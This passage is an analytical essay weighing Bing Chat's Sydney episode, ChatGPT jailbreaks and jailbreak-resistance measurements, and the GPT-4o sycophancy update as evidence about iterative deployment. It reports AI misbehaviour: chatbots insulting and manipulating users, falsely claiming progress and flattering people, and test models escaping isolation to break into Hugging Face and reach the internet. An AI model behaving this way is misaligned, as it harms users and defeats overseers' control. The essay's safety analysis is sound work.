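# Deployment incidents as evidence for and against iterative deployment

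## Iterative deployment and two readings of its failures

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing successive AI systems to the public and using what developers learn from each one to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, follows it as a policy. The practice leads to deployment incidents, which are problems that become apparent when people use a system after its release. Some observers see an incident as feedback that no laboratory could have supplied, while others see it as a sign that the developer tested too little before release. Three episodes provide evidence for both readings: the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023, the jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse) that users have found for ChatGPT since late 2022, and an update to the model GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025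 because it flattered people.

### OpenAI's argument for releasing in steps

OpenAI explains the policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles from March 2025. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person, to arrive as a sudden break from everything before it. In that case, experience with ordinary products would teach little, and the only way to prepare would be to practice by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If each system resembles its successor, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, which requires people to use it. OpenAI adds that release gives society time to adapt, and concludes that "deployment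 aids rather than opposes safety."

The case for iterative deployment assumes that each model is similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, that the method works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from their predecessors. OpenAI partly agrees. In the same statement, it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and says future risks may require it to restrict a model to trusted users, or to release tools the model has developed without releasing the model itself.

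In the statement, OpenAI cited GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, as an example of the old, overcautious thinking. It had at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, then released a partial version and, some months later, the full one. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in those discussions, also objected to the statement, replying that this already was iterative deployment. The company released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step, and Brundage said none of that depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Nolan reports that Brundage worried about the burden of proof OpenAI's account implied, under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone produces "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers."

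If Brundage is right about GPT-2, withholding a model is as much a part of iterative deployment as releasing one, and the disagreement is about the pace of release and who has to prove what.

By late 2026 OpenAI had moved some way towards that broader version. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires the model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before each move between these stages. OpenAI also said it had held back models that needed more time to meet its standards.

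### What users find and testers do not

The case for the feedback reading rests on the variety and volume of real use. Users do things that testers do not imagine. Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI wrote in early 2026 that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab before deployment," and that "unknown unknowns" appear once a model is exposed to the full range of real use. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a person who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT supplied code that removed entire rows, without asking what the person meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake came to light only when the user ran the code and complained that all the data had gone.

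Even when testers have imagined the right situation, they can miss a rare failure because they run far fewer conversations than users do. Suppose a failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a developer tests 10,000 conversations drawn from the same mix as real use. The chance that all of them go well is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905, so the test has roughly a 10% chance of showing the failure at least once. Over 100 million conversations after release, the same failure appears about 1,000 times. The developer would need about 300,000 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once before release, and a single occurrence is easy to dismiss as a fluke.

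Real tests do not sample prompts at random. Red teams, whose members deliberately try to make a system fail, can find a rare failure quickly if they suspect it exists. If nobody suspects it and the test prompts leave out the circumstances that trigger it, a larger test of the same kind will not find it.

A developer also can't learn from a thousand failures among 100 million conversations if it never notices them. Sheahan had AI models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, and then judge whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for its models. More capable models were better judges, and Sheahan concludes that even o1, a leading OpenAI model only a year earlier, was not good enough. In 2023, therefore, a developer had to rely much more on user complaints.

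OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the best recent evidence that the whole cycle can work. While employees were using a model built to work alone for long periods, it took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It found that progress on the new tests went along with safer behaviour in actual use. This is good evidence for learning from real work, but weaker evidence for learning from public use, because the users were employees and the company was watching closely.

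### What developers could have found first

The same arithmetic limits the excuse. A failure that occurs in 1 of 1,000 conversations has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of not appearing in a representative test of 10,000. If a failure that common reaches the public, the likely explanations are that the developer tested the wrong things, tested very little, or saw the problem and released anyway. Some of Sheahan's own examples may be failures of this kind. In one, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and then claimed progress it had not made. In another, it ended eight consecutive turns with much the same question. Sheahan gives no rates, so we cannot tell how small a test would have caught these failures, but neither seems to need millions of users to discover.

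Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Nolan that OpenAI's statement was "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without properly containing and checking it first. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public."

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi made the fullest version of the argument in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill. A drug company may not sell a medicine with known safety problems and promise to learn from the patients. It must first show that the drug is safe and effective in controlled trials, on volunteers who have agreed to the risk. Mizrahi wants AI companies to bear the same burden of proof. The comparison also lends some support to iterative deployment because, as Mizrahi notes,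 researchers keep studying a drug after approval, in larger populations and over longer periods. But that study follows a proof of safety, which is easier to give for a drug because it can be tested against a stated use. People use a chatbot for almost anything, so it is hard to say what a proof of safety would cover.

Mizrahi's point about who is harmed is harder to answer. The 1,000 failures that make a rare problem visible happen to 1,000 people, or nearly that many. In the Excel macro case, the user had lost the data regardless of what OpenAI learned.

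Developers can learn from a mistake only if someone is still able to fix it, and a long run of recoverable failures is little evidence about the first unrecoverable one. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present systems, but only if "you use it in part to figure out when to stop." He finds it strange to respond to serious doubt about a system's safety by deploying it, and stranger still if nobody can reverse the deployment. He also distinguishes open deployment from closed deployment, which leaves the developer with better options if something goes wrong. Bing Chat, ChatGPT and GPT-4o all ran on company servers, so they were closed deployments.

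OpenAI accepts a limit of this sort in principle. Its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets rules for dangerous capabilities, requires the company to sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches the "High" threshold. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. Whether a company can recognise in time that a model has reached the threshold remains in dispute.

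### Four questions for each incident

Neither reading has to be true of every incident. Four questions help to tell which one fits a given case.

1. Could the developer have known of the problem before release? Earlier reports, warnings from staff or a cheap test that would have exposed it all favour the under-testing reading.
2. Did public use reveal something that tests could not? A developer may have skipped an easy test and still have learned something from the public that no test would have shown, so this needs an answer of its own.
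3. Did the fix work, and did it last? Feedback makes the next system safer only if the developer can act on it.
4. What did the episode cost, and could anyone undo it? A rollback, in which the developer replaces a released version with the one before it, restores the software. It does not reverse what people did on bad advice in the meantime.

Incidents are hard to interpret even with good questions. After a failure, the one warning that proved right stands out from all those that came to nothing, so the failure looks more foreseeable than it was. Hindsight can also make caution look silly, as it does with GPT-2, whose feared misuse did not materialise. But Mowshowitz argues that releasing it in stages was a way to test the fear "while still being able to turn the damn thing off." A fair answer to the question about foresight should depend only on what the developer knew, or could easily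 have found out, on the day of release.

There is also no comparison case. Microsoft released Bing Chat in February 2023 without a further six months of testing, so nobody can say how many of its problems that testing would have removed.

Failures that testing prevents usually leave no public trace. A rare exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Had OpenAI kept quiet, outsiders could not have counted this as a success for testing. A list of only public incidents therefore makes testing look worse than it is, though it also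 leaves out failures that users suffered and never reported.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal tests, although both readings treat release as the point at which danger to outsiders begins. The tests measured the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced to show the full risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and also broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The model chiefly involved was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot."

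No decision about public release could have prevented this incident. It weakens the case for simply testing more, because the test itself caused the harm. It also gives little support to the feedback reading, because OpenAI learned a good deal without any public users, and the test harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. Mizrahi's complaint about consent applies to Hugging Face as much as to any ChatGPT user.

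An incident soon tested the repairs. On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the work, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that improves a model through trial and feedback.

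## What was known before Bing Chat was released

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that could search the web. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI did not release under that name until March. Microsoft gradually admitted people from a waiting list.

Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which the chatbot insulted them, lied to them or manipulated them emotionally. According to an NPR report that GBH carried, the chatbot complained to Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, about press coverage of its errors. It then called him ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours and said he could not sleep that night. It called itself Sydney, declared its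 love for Roose and insisted that he did not really love his spouse. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

On 15 February, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, its account of the first week, that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-generated answers were a thumbs up and that the trouble arose in chats of 15 or more questions. The ratings were of answers, so the 71% is weak evidence about long conversations.

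Microsoft's two explanations were that a very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes picks up the user's tone. Both make sense given how Bing worked. With each new message, the system sent the model recent conversation history, search results and standing instructions, so an odd or hostile reply became part of the input for the next one. The second explanation fits the rake exchange poorly, because Roose had changed his tone and the chatbot matched it only briefly.

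Microsoft then capped chats at five questions per session and 50 per day. Within about a week it had raised the limits to six and 60, Tom Warren of The Verge reported in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*. Warren also found that the chatbot now refused many queries and gave very basic replies to others. Microsoft later added a turn counter and a choice of tones, and announced changes to replies that had seemed "defensive or adversarial." By June the company had expanded the limits again, according to Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*.

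The cap worked at once because it ended chats after five questions, and the model began to misbehave only around the fifteenth. Microsoft's later decision to loosen the cap is better evidence that the problem was fixed, since it suggests that the company had come to trust the chatbot in longer conversations.

### Microsoft's case for learning in public

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that problems of this kind "would be impossible to discover in the lab." *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) presents this remark alongside much earlier complaints. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, made a more modest claim, telling NPR that Microsoft had not expected people to talk to a search engine for hours about personal matters and that the bad cases were "a handful" among about a million testers.

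Microsoft had tested the chatbot before releasing it. Its account, *The new Bing* (April 2023), says that in late summer 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI began trying to get harmful responses from GPT-4 without added safeguards. A second team then ran many rounds of adversarial tests on the Bing chatbot itself before the preview. Microsoft presents the waiting list as a further safeguard, which let it see how people used and misused the product before a wider release. It lists "conversational drift," its name for what happened in long chats, among the things it learned during the preview.

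This is respectable evidence for the feedback reading, since experts attacked the system for months and a serious fault still reached the public. But the same account describes a tool that could have found the fault. Microsoft's staff wrote templates for conversations likely to go wrong, had an AI system play the user, and used GPT-4 to label the results. According to Semafor, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had built such "measurement pipelines" before release. A simulated user can keep a chat going for 20 turns about as easily as for three. Microsoft names jailbreaks, harmful content and claims unsupported by the search results as the targets of its new measures, and a chatbot's declaration of love for a married columnist could fall outside all three.

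Mehdi's "handful" out of a million also compares the bad cases with the wrong total, because the relevant figure is the share of long chats that went wrong. To use invented figures, suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 runs past 15 questions and that 1 in 20 of those turns hostile. A test of 10,000 typical conversations would have about a 39% chance of showing any hostility, so this would look like a rare failure that only mass use exposes. But someone who deliberately held 60 long conversations, perhaps a week's work, would have about a 95% chance of seeing it. Several reporters ran into the behaviour within days, which suggests that it was not very rare among people who kept talking.

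Microsoft learned from releasing Bing Chat that people were using it for "social entertainment," a use the company said in its first-week report that it had not fully envisioned. It is hard to learn in a laboratory what the public will want from a search engine, but testers can find out how the model behaves in a long personal conversation by having one before release.

Microsoft also had particular reason to try. In 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter. Users provoked Tay into racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. Scott said on a podcast in February 2023 that Microsoft had needed to solve the problems behind Tay to avoid repeating the mistake. Tay showed how quickly people push a chatbot to its limits, though its failure was not a specific warning of Sydney, because Tay learned from its users in a way that Bing Chat did not. Arvind Narayanan, a computer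 scientist at Princeton, told NPR that Microsoft had not released Bing Chat responsibly, though he accepted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors.

### The complaint from India

On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the preview and a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude Bing chatbot. The chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became abusive after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When she threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would believe her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed." It answered an attempt at feedback with "I am perfect and superior." Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, found all the same misbehaviour in this exchange as in the February conversations. Mollman could not confirm that the replies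 were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

Gupta was not the only one to complain. *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (Marcus, 2023) cites another post from 5 December, and Semafor quoted a user who wanted the bot "removed or fixed completely." The customer service representative replied by asking whether this was a Bing issue.

Microsoft replied that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature using "earlier models," which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. If so, Gupta may have been complaining about a different model from the one released in February. But the statement does not identify the model that answered Gupta, two years after the tests began. OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Warren's sources said that Sydney had far less personality until late that year. A change of model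 would explain why a dull chatbot became abusive. This is a fairly good inference, but the replies Gupta posted do not show which model produced them.

The complaint was useful even if it concerned an older version of Sydney, as Microsoft said. Someone could have spent an afternoon trying the same conversation on the replacement to see whether it was also abusive.

It is less clear who at Microsoft knew. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, wrote in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type." According to Semafor, he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. But The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive responses dating back to November.

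These accounts describe different failures. If Parakhin is right, users found and reported the problem, but their reports did not reach anyone who could fix it. If The Star is right, Microsoft knew of the problem and released the chatbot before fixing it well enough. Both accounts could be true if they describe different teams. A wider release would fix neither failure, since Microsoft already had the feedback in both cases. Gupta's complaint supports part of the feedback reading, because it came from an ordinary user rather than a red team. It also shows that a small test in one country was enough to produce the warning.

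### OpenAI's advice and the joint safety board

In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early that year against rushing its technology into Bing "without training it more," as quoted by HKCERT. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft told TheWrap, for *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, that it did not comment on rumours. The story also appeared after Bing Chat's embarrassing release, when people at OpenAI had reason to remember their own caution. Still, a warning about this model in this product deserves more weight than a general lesson from Tay. If the report is accurate, Microsoft released Bing Chat against the advice of the people who knew the model best.

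Warren's sources said that Microsoft had planned to announce the new Bing in late February but moved the event up by a couple of weeks to counter Google's chatbot, Bard. Two more weeks would not have allowed much retraining, but they would have been enough to test the chatbot in some long conversations.

The two companies already had a body meant to settle such questions, the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) dates the board's procedures to 2021. OpenAI said the board was to approve decisions by either company to release models above a certain capability level, and that GPT-4 was the first such release.

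Microsoft may have bypassed the board on that first occasion. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* On 7 April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker published an investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), they reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.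 Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored."

Microsoft first told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, and later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam reports that the confirmation came after the New Yorker article, but accounts differ on the date, so it is unclear how long Microsoft took to correct its denial.

The accounts also disagree about which model was involved. According to a court report on SarkariForms, McCauley testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had wrongly claimed to have legal advice that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review before its launch in India. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023, so it cannot have been the model in a 2022 test. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* noted that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also gave evidence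 about Altman and the approval of GPT-4 Turbo, but did not connect this to India. Perhaps McCauley or the court report combined two disputes, one about GPT-4 in India and another about GPT-4 Turbo a year later.

Even if the test in India was unapproved, the February release may have been approved, and OpenAI says that the board did review GPT-4. A review in 2022 might not have caught Sydney's behavior, since the reviewers might have kept their own chats short. But it would have given a named group of people a reason to ask what had happened in India, and they could have found Gupta's complaint on a public forum.

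Bing Chat is therefore only a partial test of OpenAI's policy. Microsoft chose the product, the date and the limits on its use, reportedly against OpenAI's advice, and released GPT-4 to the public a month before OpenAI did. But OpenAI supplied the model, helped test it and shared a board with Microsoft that had authority over releases by either company. A developer that wants to release its systems in careful steps also has to get its partners to follow those steps, which OpenAI apparently could not do here.

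## Whether fixes to ChatGPT jailbreaks have lasted

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview on 30 November 2022. It had trained the model to refuse requests for harmful help, but *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022), an AI Incident Database post from the following week, reported that users got round the refusals in "less than a day." Members of the AI community shared their tests of the chatbot's limits in what *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* called "an avalanche of tweets," so others could soon use what one person had found. That December, the writer Scott Alexander put the number of prompts that made ChatGPT misbehave in the thousands, though this was an impression and not a count.

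OpenAI knew about the weakness before users found it. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) admitted that ChatGPT "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions," and that its filter for unsafe content would miss some cases and block some harmless ones. The wording suggests that OpenAI had already seen this happen. OpenAI learned from the release how many ways there were to get around the refusals, and how quickly users would find and share them.

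OpenAI asked users to report bad answers through the ChatGPT interface and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. It was particularly interested in harm that could arise in "non-adversarial conditions," which excludes jailbreaks. It also promised regular updates to the model, but there is little public evidence of which jailbreaks it blocked in the first weeks or how long each fix lasted.

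Developers can't rely on users to report jailbreaks. Someone who tricks a model into giving harmful help has got what they wanted, so they have less reason to complain than a Bing tester whom the chatbot had insulted. Developers hear from hobbyists and researchers who publish their results, but have to find quieter attackers on their own.

### Lessons for GPT-4 and the limits of patching

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a step in iterative deployment. It said that experience with two earlier models, GPT-3 and Codex, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and that it would apply what it learned from this release to more capable systems. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months using lessons from ChatGPT and from its own adversarial testing to improve the model's behaviour. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to respond to requests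 for disallowed content.

That was a large improvement in one model generation and the best early evidence for the feedback reading. But OpenAI credited users and testers together, and the public had used ChatGPT for only three and a half months by then. A model can also become much better at refusing straightforward harmful requests without becoming much harder for a determined attacker to trick.

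Alexander had already argued that patches of this kind could not give OpenAI control over its models. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The model generalises, so a penalty for one offensive answer also discourages similar ones. But when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to stop a story-writing model from producing violent scenes this way, it needed about 6,000 examples of failure to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts could still produce violence afterwards. If each further 6,000 examples halved the rate again, 60,000 would cut it to about a thousandth of the original. An ordinary user might never see a failure at that rate, but a million people looking for one would find many.

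Alexander also thought that training against one fault would often produce another. A model penalised for being unhelpful may make things up, and one penalised for offending people may refuse to state plain facts.

He thought patching had some use. He expected that OpenAI might bring its chatbots up to the usual standard of computer security, where intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can get past the protections but everyone else uses the product as intended. He thought this strategy would fail once a single mistake could be disastrous, or once a model could behave well while people were watching and badly when they weren't. We can check at least the first part of this forecast against the later record.

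### Blocking a known method

Developers can now block a particular jailbreak fairly reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression tests, in which the company tries jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on the new model to check that they still fail. This guards against one way a fix can lapse, the return of an old weakness in a new model.

Anthropic, a rival developer, had to fix a jailbreak in public. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly afterwards, which Anthropic denied. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. On 12 June the government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic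 could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations for dangerous requests, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Alexander predicted this kind of trade-off, although it need not be permanent. Anthropic later said that the next version, Fable 5.1, produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though more than its Opus 5 model.

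Anthropic argues that the reported jailbreak was minor, since every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but others can check the claim by trying those models. Anthropic also wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

### Making attacks more expensive

The best measurements of resistance over time come from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose staff pose as attackers and try to defeat companies' safeguards. They look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests for help with biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break the earlier system with a method that was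 already public. The later system took more than seven hours and required a new method, about 40 times as much effort.

The institute does not name the two systems, so they may not be versions of the same company's product. The comparison also covers only one pair, and expert hours are a rough measure. The hours may even understate the progress. Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, said that its attackers develop more sophisticated methods whenever the defenders improve. If so, the attackers had better methods when they tested the later system and still needed far longer.

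The improvement depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Davies described one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Breaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while users post screenshots of vile output from its model.

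Newer tests suggest that the best-defended models have improved further. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the nonprofit FAR.AI in July 2026, compared four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI assembled attacks automatically from known components and counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5, finding a jailbreak that worked in every field tested cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI also jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000.

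The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts helped design. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 attacks of that type would work. We learn nothing about types of attack that the testers did not include, and FAR.AI deliberately held some back.

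Two models have therefore resisted one serious test, but there is no good evidence that any model resists every attacker. By late 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. This is compatible with FAR.AI's results because the institute's experts could spend hours adapting to one target, whereas FAR.AI's main figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. Neither result shows that a developer has removed the underlying weakness.

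OpenAI reported another improvement with its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. But half the prompts in each fixed test set came from an automated attacker that was not used in Astra's training, so good results cannot come only from memorising old attacks.

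Someone who keeps trying may still jailbreak a model that refuses 91.5% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and these tests left out the classifiers OpenAI adds to the public product. But the calculation shows why OpenAI also runs a stricter test, in which an attacker adapts over several turns and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

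### Public users, paid testers and research

Neither OpenAI nor the institute says how much of this improvement came from public use and how much from paid testers and research. Public use clearly contributed. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult user conversations, and the institute broke the earlier of the two systems it tested with a method already in circulation. FAR.AI found components for some of its successful jailbreaks on public forums and in code repositories.

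Even so, most of the evidence suggests that the gains came from deliberate investment. The institute attributes them to safety training, separate monitoring systems and organised efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Davies said his team had worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers, to find attacks and help fix them. OpenAI credits intensive automated red teaming with improving GPT-5.6's defences against universal jailbreaks.

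Public exposure has not been enough to make every model with millions of users hard to break. Grok and Gemini have had public users for years, and FAR.AI still broke both cheaply with techniques that other developers already defend against. The greatest progress has been against biological misuse, where companies have concentrated their money. Public feedback seems unlikely to have driven that progress, since the jailbreaks people post online are more often about offensive or toxic answers. The public embarrassments of 2022 may have persuaded companies to spend the money, but that would be evidence that publicity helps, not that learning from users does.

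Greater capability alone doesn't make models secure either. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. These results give little support to a plan to release a model now and wait for a more capable one to fix the problem.

### Why stronger models need stronger defences

OpenAI's early safeguards stopped ChatGPT from explaining how to hotwire a car. A user who got around them learned little that they couldn't have found with a search engine. By September 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra. With the right tools and access, that model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Jailbreaking it could give an attacker an ability that few people have.

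Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks reflects this difference. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating whatever the others are. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else could have been serious. The same jailbreak would get a zero on the first score today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

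Safeguards can improve while the danger grows. Suppose a developer cuts the number of successful attacks to a fortieth, but each success can do 100 times as much damage. The expected harm is then two and a half times what it was. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak also offers little protection for long after an attacker publishes a working method, since others can copy it. Safety then depends on how fast the developer can block the method, though even a fast patch can't undo help that someone has already received. Anthropic is setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock.

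The UK AI Security Institute makes a more limited case for imperfect defences, arguing that if they keep most attackers from using a dangerous ability for a while, governments and companies can use the delay to prepare. The delay may be short. The institute cites estimates that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. Users can cheaply remove an open model's refusals, and the developer can't patch copies they have already downloaded.

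## What testing missed in the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The version OpenAI released on 25 April was strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of the truth or their own interests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential." When another user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of the user for speaking "so clearly and powerfully," according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

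OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what went wrong, so we know more about this release decision than about Microsoft's.

### How flattery came to score higher

The fault arose in reinforcement learning, where several reward signals score each response and training favours those with the highest combined score. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. The signals' relative weights affect how the finished model behaves.

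OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

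An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply to a bad business plan 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, candour wins. Now give the main signal a weight of 0.6 and user feedback a weight of 0.4:

- candid reply: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68
- flattering reply: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

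Training now rewards flattery more than candour, although the main signal still scores candour higher by the same margin as before. With these scores, flattery wins once user feedback has more than a third of the total weight. At a weight of 0.2, candour still wins by 0.74 to 0.66, so a developer who tested that change alone would see nothing wrong. If a second change with the same bias takes another 0.2 of the weight from the main signal, flattery wins.

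OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI staff reached much the same diagnosis, concluding that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

### The decision to release

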